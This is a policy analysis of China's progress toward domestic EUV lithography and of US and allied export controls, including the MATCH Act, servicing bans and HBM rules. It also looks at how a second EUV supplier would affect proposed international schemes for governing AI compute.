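*External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (Ma, 2026), a China Daily article, cites sources at leading Chinese chipmakers who see "significant progress" in resist. But the progress that Asia Times describes is in resists for 45 nm chips, and China's target of supplying 40 percent of its own resist in 2026 covers all types. With domestic EUV light sources to test on, Chinese firms may still have a usable EUV resist by the time a scanner is ready.

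Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* reports that Hoya dominates the market for mask blanks, the mirrored plates that mask makers pattern. Because a finished mask can print many wafers, cutting off blanks would first affect new chip designs, and fabs would be unable to replace worn or damaged masks. Fabs also need to check masks for flaws. Lasertec, a Japanese company, sells systems that inspect patterned masks using EUV light, and Fortune (2024) describes it as having a near-monopoly on inspection for EUV production. Without such a system, a fab could still find mask flaws by printing wafers and looking for repeated defects, but only after the flaws had ruined chips.

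Each EUV scanner also needs a machine that coats wafers with resist and develops the printed pattern. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2021 that Tokyo Electron had 100 percent of the market for the EUV versions of these machines. Lin and colleagues list lithography and coaters and developers as the categories where China is least self-sufficient. Japan could therefore limit how many EUV lines China runs by restricting exports of these machines, even if China made its own scanners.

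### Parts, servicing and bonding tools

A scanner assembled in China may still depend on foreign parts. The Shenzhen prototype reportedly contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to TrendForce, and its builders have struggled to obtain optics as precise as Zeiss's. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to others, according to the AI Futures Project. Zeiss does its EUV work in a subsidiary that deals only with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. Builders can find parts for one prototype through intermediaries, but a production line needs the same parts every month. A Chinese scanner in volume production would therefore almost certainly have Chinese optics and a Chinese light source. It might still rely on less specialised Japanese or European parts, which allied governments do not stop Chinese toolmakers from buying, according to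 McGuire.

Export controls on servicing would affect an EUV line mainly through its immersion scanners, which would still print most of the layers. The American Enterprise Institute says these scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. CNAS (2025) estimates that ending that maintenance would significantly degrade China's fleet within a year.

A wider servicing ban would probably hurt China most in the next few years. Chinese immersion scanners suitable for 7 nm chips are likely to enter volume production before Chinese EUV scanners do, and they would remove much of China's dependence on foreign servicing. Chinese fabs are already preparing for a wider ban by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. SMIC has kept producing and expanding since American companies stopped servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, though with help from suppliers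 in allied countries.

Controls on design software would slow Huawei without stopping it. Chinese software already handles 7 nm-class chips, but an EUV process also needs software that corrects masks for the way EUV light behaves. China's national chip fund is now directing money towards design software as well as lithography, according to Tom's Hardware.

Controls on bonding tools, which join the copper pads of stacked dies, are already weak. The United States bars its companies from supplying any tools to advanced Chinese fabs, but its allies restrict only certain advanced tools. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* names the Dutch company Besi among the leading suppliers of packaging equipment. Piotech, a Chinese maker of deposition tools, has also begun selling bonding machines. Huawei has shipped a phone processor made of stacked dies, so stricter controls on bonding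 tools now would mainly limit how fast it could extend stacking to accelerators.

### How much leverage would be left?

The case that little would remain starts with the scanner being the hardest machine in the fab to copy. A country that could make EUV mirrors and light sources in quantity would probably not take long to make mask inspection systems or resist coaters, and it would have had a decade or more to work on them. If the domestic share of equipment kept growing at the pace Yole Group expects up to 2030, it would reach about 64 percent by 2038, when ASML's history suggests China could be starting volume production with EUV. China also requires at least half the equipment for new fab capacity to be domestic, which guarantees its toolmakers customers even while their machines are inferior.

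McGuire, who supports strong controls, argues that Washington can restrict China's supply of advanced chips only as long as China can't make them itself. If the controls failed and China had a working EUV scanner, it could expand chip production without Washington's permission, even if only slowly.

The opposing case is that the controls have always been meant to maintain a lead, which can continue after the monopoly ends. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in 2022 that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the lead should be as large as possible. ASML will keep improving its scanners. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's 2028 Feynman accelerator, with its stacked logic, will have more than 500 million transistors per mm², against 137 million for Huawei's best chip of that year. Chinese EUV chips will probably arrive about a decade after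 that, and even then it would take more than two weak Chinese scanners to match each of ASML's.

ASML's newest machines may widen the gap with China less than their price suggests. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* puts ASML's high-NA scanner, which prints finer features than standard EUV, at $350 million. But TSMC has repeatedly said it will not use high-NA scanners through its 1.4 nm-class generation. At TSMC, ASML's lead over the next few years will therefore come more from speed and reliability than from finer features, and a Chinese manufacturer could also improve its speed and reliability with practice.

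The two cases rest on different answers to a few questions of fact:

- **Japanese supplies.** If a Chinese fab could not run EUV without Japanese resist, Tokyo could halt its output. The leverage would then belong to Japan, which has not publicly committed to using it.
- **Growth in scanner productivity.** If Chinese machines improved as quickly as ASML's did after 2018, limits on scale would last only a few years.
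- **Domestic equipment on advanced lines.** A high domestic share at SMIC's 28 nm plants would say little about a 5 nm line. The share on SMIC's N+3 lines would be much better evidence, but SMIC keeps it secret.

The cases also assume different goals. A modest supply of EUV chips could defeat the goal of keeping China from training any model above some fixed level. If the goal is to keep the American lead large, controls on materials and tools could help for years after the first Chinese scanner started operating. Preserving the lead is more realistic, since China already has enough compute for a frontier training run.

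### EUV as a chokepoint in AI agreements

ASML's monopoly also matters to people who want international limits on AI itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI through its hardware, from checks on cloud customers to meters built into chips. Ansari warns that all of them depend on chip manufacturing staying concentrated in a few places.

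*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists restrictions on EUV machines and on materials such as wafers among the tools for halting dangerous AI development. It also outlines a moratorium on making new AI chips. The moratorium would work because chip production is expensive, fragile and confined to dozens of fabs, and rival governments could each check that the fabs had stopped. As a last resort, one side might impose the moratorium alone.

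*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would keep a register of critical items, including EUV scanners, Zeiss optics, Cymer lasers, masks, resists and bonding machines. Suppliers would declare every transfer, and inspectors would check the declarations against what they found in fabs. Countries would also receive quotas for making AI chips. Violators could lose access to the registered equipment.

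A second supplier would weaken some of these schemes more than others. The threat to withhold scanners would lose most of its effect on China, and a moratorium there would require Chinese consent, because nobody outside China could impose one by stopping ASML's deliveries. Counting machines would also be harder. ASML publishes how many EUV scanners it ships, but China has kept its project secret, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

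Monitoring fabs would remain more feasible than denying them equipment. Barnett and colleagues note that satellite images and electricity use can verify that a fab has shut down, and these methods work no matter who built the scanner. They also rate detection of new fab construction as technically ready. Ansari finds that many states would reject a system that gave a few chip-producing countries, chiefly the United States, control over everyone's hardware. A second supplier of EUV scanners might remove that political obstacle.

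The timing matters most for meters and off-switches built into chips. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread, so work begun in 2027 would finish between 2032 and 2035. Chinese EUV production would probably start after that if China moves at ASML's pace, but might start sooner if it moves twice as fast. SMIC already makes Ascend chips outside this system with immersion DUV, so a Chinese EUV scanner would enlarge an existing gap.

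### Would China export its scanners?

Chinese toolmakers are already seeking customers abroad. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports that AMEC, which specializes in etching equipment, has more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines worldwide, but it does not say how many are outside China. TrendForce reports that TSMC is testing AMEC's 5 nm etching tool on its own lines, which suggests that foreign chipmakers will consider Chinese equipment if it is good enough.

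China would probably not export scanners until much later, because domestic demand would absorb the early ones. Making enough logic and HBM for Epoch AI's optimistic 2030 case would take roughly 200 weak scanners, slightly more than the 181 that ASML had shipped by the end of 2022. If a Chinese manufacturer repeated ASML's ramp in the late 2030s, it would have few machines to spare before the early 2040s. Beijing could still send a few abroad earlier for political reasons. The buyer would also need the rest of an advanced fab, and most companies able to run one can already buy from ASML.

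China could export finished accelerators sooner than scanners, since a buyer needs only a data centre to use them. Countries that cannot get Nvidia chips, or don't want the conditions attached, could then build up computing power without American permission. Exported scanners would have a slower but more lasting effect. Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on the threat of cutting violators off from ASML, which would matter little to a country that could buy from China instead. An agreement among only the United States and its allies would no longer be enough, and China would have to apply the same export rules.

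### Chip and memory controls

As equipment controls weakened, Washington could rely more on its controls over finished chips and HBM, but chip controls would have less effect as Chinese output grew. Three million H200s would far exceed Huawei's projected output in 2028 but equal only 12 to 18 percent of what it might make in 2033 with forty EUV scanners. Withholding newer chips would matter more than withholding H200s, because Chinese companies would still want Nvidia's best chips for training. Controls on renting foreign data centres would remain useful for the same reason, though neither measure would reduce the supply of chips China made itself.

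HBM controls target a separate bottleneck and could limit Huawei's output even after it had EUV. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the leaders, according to Epoch AI. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* notes that the December 2024 rules also covered the machines used to make HBM. Washington barred foreign companies from selling a wide range of tools made with American technology to sixteen organisations, including XMC, one of China's HBM developers. McGuire notes that key allies are exempt from such rules, which leaves gaps unless those allies adopt their own controls.

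HBM controls restrict China most now, while its own HBM production is small, and they will probably be weakest when a Chinese scanner arrives. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in 2028 with 14.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, more than three times that of its best current chip. CXMT would have another decade to improve before the late 2030s. HBM controls can therefore limit China's stock of compute in the years before it has EUV, but they are unlikely to replace the EUV ban afterwards.

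## Would tighter controls now delay a Chinese scanner or hasten it?

Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment would probably slow China's output of AI chips in the late 2020s. They might also bring a Chinese EUV scanner forward by a year or two, though no published estimate exists and they could instead delay it. They can't add much urgency to the EUV project, because since 2019 Chinese chipmakers have had no way to get an EUV scanner except by building one. The current dispute is over immersion DUV machines, which ASML still sells and services in China. In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing a bill, the MATCH Act, that would restrict both the sales and the servicing.

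### The acceleration argument

Critics of export controls argue that each new restriction on foreign tools gives Chinese toolmakers customers they would otherwise lack. For years Chinese scanner makers had few, because chipmakers that could choose freely bought better foreign machines. This also slowed development, since a new scanner improves mainly through use, as the fab runs wafers on it and reports the faults. Under tighter controls, the critics say, chipmakers that would have bought from ASML have to try a domestic machine, and its maker gets both the revenue and the data.

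Peter Wennink, who then ran ASML, told Bloomberg in January 2023 that China would eventually develop the machines itself if it could not buy them. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, made a similar argument in July 2026, after news that the state-backed company Aishengna was building immersion scanners. She told Sterling that the controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". She said Chinese firms already doubted they could rely on Dutch machines and might have to take a domestic one or nothing.

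Sales figures fit this account. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

Lost sales could also weaken foreign toolmakers. China provided 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share of Applied Materials' and Tokyo Electron's. Those sales help pay for the research that keeps the companies ahead of Chinese rivals. ASML depends on China less than it did in 2024, when Chinese buyers accounted for 40 percent of its equipment sales.

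Many of the people who argue that tighter controls would hasten a Chinese scanner would lose money or influence under those controls. ASML, for example, expects about €9 billion from China this year. Chinese state media also promote the argument, as in Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, whose headline cites experts saying that restrictions only make China stronger. Beijing's objections to the controls suggest that it doesn't fully believe this, although it could expect controls to help its toolmakers in the long run and still oppose them because they would hurt its chipmakers in the meantime. Beijing also seems to treat chips and tools differently, since it held up Nvidia's H200s but let Chinese fabs stock up on ASML scanners.

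### The reply

Supporters of tighter controls say the controls would delay a Chinese scanner. CNAS argues that China has been trying to build its own AI supply chain for over a decade, so new restrictions would not change its goal. They would slow its progress, because China has few experienced lithography engineers. If ASML stopped maintaining its scanners in China, some of those engineers would have to keep the old machines running instead of developing new ones.

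The American Enterprise Institute focuses on the chips China can already make with imported machines. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, and the think tank estimates that Chinese buyers took close to 90 of them, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. SMIC uses such machines to print Huawei's AI chips. On this view, selling China more scanners to discourage it from building its own lets it make more AI chips today.

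McGuire makes the same case for the MATCH Act, calling it critical to allied dominance in advanced chipmaking and citing widespread Chinese efforts to exploit gaps in the current rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). He also has a stake in the debate. He worked on technology at the US National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, according to the page for CSIS's podcast *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, and the main controls date from that period.

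Both sides accept that the Chinese government wants its own scanners, but they disagree about whether its ambition is enough to produce them if chipmakers don't have to use them.

### Ambition before the controls, customers after

The table sets the main Chinese steps in lithography beside the foreign restrictions.

| Year | China | Foreign controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | SMEE founded to build scanners | |
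| 2011 | SMEE builds a 90 nm prototype | |
| 2015 | Industrial plan sets EUV as a goal | |
| 2019 | | Netherlands blocks EUV exports |
| 2020 | | Huawei loses access to TSMC |
| 2021 | Huawei takes a central role in EUV | |
| 2022 | | US restricts a wide range of chipmaking tools |
| 2023 | State-owned shareholders set up Aishengna | Dutch require licences for better immersion scanners |
| 2025 | EUV prototype completed; fabs must buy half their new equipment at home | |
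| 2026 | Aishengna's first scanners due at chipmakers for testing | |

CNAS is right that China wanted its own scanners before the controls. It had a scanner company, SMEE, 17 years before the EUV ban and an EUV goal four years before it. But SMEE's record supports critics who argue that controls hasten a Chinese scanner, because even with state backing it won few customers while chipmakers could buy from ASML. SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong are now due to test Aishengna's scanners.

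The controls only partly explain this change. Beijing's rule that half the equipment for new capacity must be domestic would push chipmakers towards Aishengna even if Washington lifted every restriction. Beijing might not have adopted the rule without the controls, but the rule now guarantees Chinese toolmakers much of the demand that further controls would create. Further controls should therefore speed them up less than the first ones did.

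Foreign toolmakers also sold more in China while the controls were in force. CNAS reports that Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest allied suppliers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The domestic share rose in a fast-growing market that foreign companies could still largely serve, so the rise is weak evidence of what a much stricter cut-off would do.

Bans do not appear to be the main cause of Chinese toolmakers' domestic sales. Lithography has the oldest and strictest ban, yet Bernstein puts its domestic share in the low single digits, compared with 31 percent for etch, where most of Lam Research's tools remain legal to sell. Lithography is much harder to copy, which explains most of the difference. Controls seem to help Chinese toolmakers win sales once they have a usable product, and to do much less before that.

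By this reasoning, stricter controls would help Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools most. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, their machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and too few to replace Tokyo Electron's quickly. Chinese immersion DUV would benefit next most, since Aishengna has a machine to sell but hasn't yet shown that it works in production.

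The effect on EUV would be indirect. Aishengna would earn more and train more engineers, some of whom could later work on EUV. But a fab with worse immersion machines would find it harder to run the test line needed to test a new EUV scanner. The estimate that EUV would arrive one or two years sooner is a guess, based on giving more weight to the first effect.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, introduced in April 2026, would write the equipment controls into law. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main restrictions in the original bill. One would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners to anyone in China. The other covers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, including all their fabs, subsidiaries and affiliates. Suppliers would need a licence to sell them equipment or spare parts or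 to service their existing machines, and officials would normally refuse it. The Commerce Department now decides such cases itself and can relax its rules, but under the act a future administration would need Congress's agreement to relax them.

The bill mainly targets allies. US rules already bar American toolmakers from servicing machines at advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so. The original version gave allied governments 150 days to match the US rules. After that, Washington would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. The rule can cover ASML's scanners because they use light sources from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in California.

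The House text became more lenient about deadlines. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered in April, allows 240 days and a single extension of up to 60 more. It also lets the government lift the extraterritorial rules for any country that adopts equivalent controls. The act expires after five years.

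December press accounts differ on how long allies would have. Hindustan Times reports eight months, which matches the House text, while UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США*, citing Politico, still reports 150 days. If President Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, the deadline would fall in late May 2027 with 150 days, in late August with 240, or in October with the extension. Chinese fabs could use that time to stockpile scanners and parts, as they did before the Dutch tightened their licensing in September 2024.

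The bill's route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades:

- **July.** The House passed its version of the NDAA by 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's, according to Gungor and Guldogan (2026), in *US House passes defense authorization bill*.
- **August.** Three conservative groups pressed House leaders to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, but Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three. One of the groups, American Compass, noted that the measures were reportedly already in an amendment to the Senate's version.
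- **Early December.** Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the measures. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

As of 5 December, neither chamber had voted on the final package, which negotiators expected to release within days. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, relaying Politico, says the final vote is due before the holiday recess. The bill will probably become law, since the NDAA almost always passes and the leaders of both parties have approved the addition.

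Eastland reports one late concession, under which ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. The concession may be small, because the House text from April already used licences for servicing, and officials were expected to judge the applications by the same standard as sales, with a presumption of denial. The effect depends on how many licences the Commerce Department grants.

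The Dutch government rejected the concession on 4 December and would look for ways to resist the law if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had told parliament that the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says allies must agree on controls together, and a French minister has said that all the EU's instruments "remain available". The bill's lead Senate sponsor, Pete Ricketts, said no when asked whether he would change it to protect European industry.

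Once China has an EUV scanner, the most useful remaining controls would be Japanese and European ones, and allied governments that Washington has overruled on immersion DUV may be less willing to impose them. Washington might conclude that it can compel its allies again, but the legal basis would be weaker because Japanese photoresist contains less American technology than a Dutch scanner does.

### What would a servicing ban do?

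ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and repair breakdowns. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines would be inoperable within a year without this servicing, a harsher forecast than CNAS's "significantly degrade". Fabs that make advanced chips would have trouble first because they use multipatterning, which works the scanners harder, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*.

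ChinaTalk itself doubts that production would stop. Most of the field engineers are Chinese, many work for local subcontractors, and the fabs could hire them at higher pay if ASML left. The specialists ASML sends from the Netherlands for some jobs would be harder to replace.

Parts are a bigger problem than labour. An immersion scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which wears out, and Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton supply the replacements. ChinaTalk finds the bill too vague to tell whether these companies could still deliver to a fab that ASML is barred from entering. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese manufacturer, might supply a substitute, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many other parts.

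Even a large loss of scanners need not reduce AI chip output much at first. Huawei's Ascend 950s need about 3,600 wafers a month, or 43,000 a year. The American Enterprise Institute puts the theoretical limit of a modern immersion scanner at 2.4 million exposures a year. Suppose that each wafer needs 100 immersion exposures, which is probably too many, and that a badly maintained scanner manages a third of the limit:

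43,000 × 100 ÷ 800,000 ≈ 5 scanners

CXMT's planned 30,000 HBM wafers a month would need another 45 scanners on the same assumptions. Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to Hindustan Times. If most of those machines are immersion models, AI chips and their memory need only about 15 percent of them.

The calculation leaves out quality. A poorly maintained scanner may still print wafers but lose the alignment that multipatterning needs, and a fab can't easily replace it with another company's machine. Demand for scanners will also grow. If CXMT reached 100,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2028, it would need about 150 scanners under the same assumptions. A servicing ban would therefore restrict the growth of China's AI chip output more than its present level.

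Other industries would suffer sooner if Beijing reserved the best scanners for AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and a shortage would raise costs for manufacturers outside China as well.

Hindustan Times also reports a warning from a lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein. If ASML could not service its machines, the machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and mine their data. The staff would very likely move, since they live in China and would need work. Dismantling the machines would change less, because the Shenzhen team has already used parts from older ASML machines. Records of how hundreds of scanners behave in daily production would be more useful to Aishengna, which has made only about five scanners.

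CNAS's point about scarce engineers applies to Aishengna too. For the first year or two of a servicing ban, keeping 340 foreign scanners running could take up the engineers it needs to improve its own scanners. After that, it would have a larger staff who better understand how a good scanner works. The ban could thus delay Chinese immersion scanners at first but improve them later.

A licensing system could avoid some of this. Washington could let ASML continue basic maintenance but refuse upgrades that improve alignment. The maintenance work would keep ASML's engineers employed and give Aishengna less opportunity. Fabs could still use their scanners for 28 nm chips but would find it harder to make denser ones. If officials refused nearly every application, as expected in the House text, the system would be close to a ban.

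### When does compute matter most?

If tighter controls reduce Chinese output, they would do so mainly between 2028 and the early or middle 2030s, when Chinese immersion scanners may be good enough for 7 nm production. If they also hasten a Chinese EUV scanner, that effect would come later, probably in the second half of the 2030s. The choice therefore depends partly on when AI computing power will matter most to national power and safety. If the decisive advances come before about 2030, controls that work until then are worth using fully, even if they leave China with a stronger chip industry afterwards. If the advances come in the late 2030s or 2040s, an earlier Chinese supply chain is a much larger loss.

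Researchers disagree widely about when machines will outperform people at every task. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of this by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and the heads of leading AI companies generally expect much earlier dates, though they benefit from that expectation. Systems that could shift military or economic power might arrive well before machines outperform people at everything.

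A simple calculation shows how much the date matters. Suppose tighter controls cut Chinese AI chip output by a share c in each of the five years from 2028 to 2032, and bring EUV forward by h years. In each of those extra years, EUV raises output by two-thirds, the top of the range for a fleet of forty scanners. The controls then break even when

R = (h × 2/3) ÷ (5 × c)

where R is how much more a given percentage of Chinese output has to matter in 2028–2032 than in the late 2030s.

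| EUV arrives sooner by | R if controls cut output by 10% | R if controls cut output by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 years | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 years | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Someone who thinks the early 2030s will probably be decisive would favour tighter controls in every row of the table. Someone who expects steady progress for decades would put R near 1 and favour tighter controls only if they cut output by a fifth and brought Chinese EUV forward by no more than a year. If CNAS is right that the controls would delay Chinese scanners, they have no long-term drawback of this kind and the date doesn't matter.

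The 10 percent column seems more realistic if Beijing gives AI chips priority on its working scanners. But the assumed gain from EUV, two-thirds, is at the high end. With a gain of one-third, every value of R would halve.

If fast AI progress saved Chinese engineers years of work on the scanner after 2030, a further year or two of delay from export controls would matter less.

An early deadline for AI makes delaying the controls more harmful. If the MATCH Act took effect in the autumn of 2027, after months of stockpiling, it would do little to reduce Chinese output before 2028. Under the House text, it would expire at the end of 2031, a year before the AI Futures Project's earliest projected date for large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese immersion scanners.
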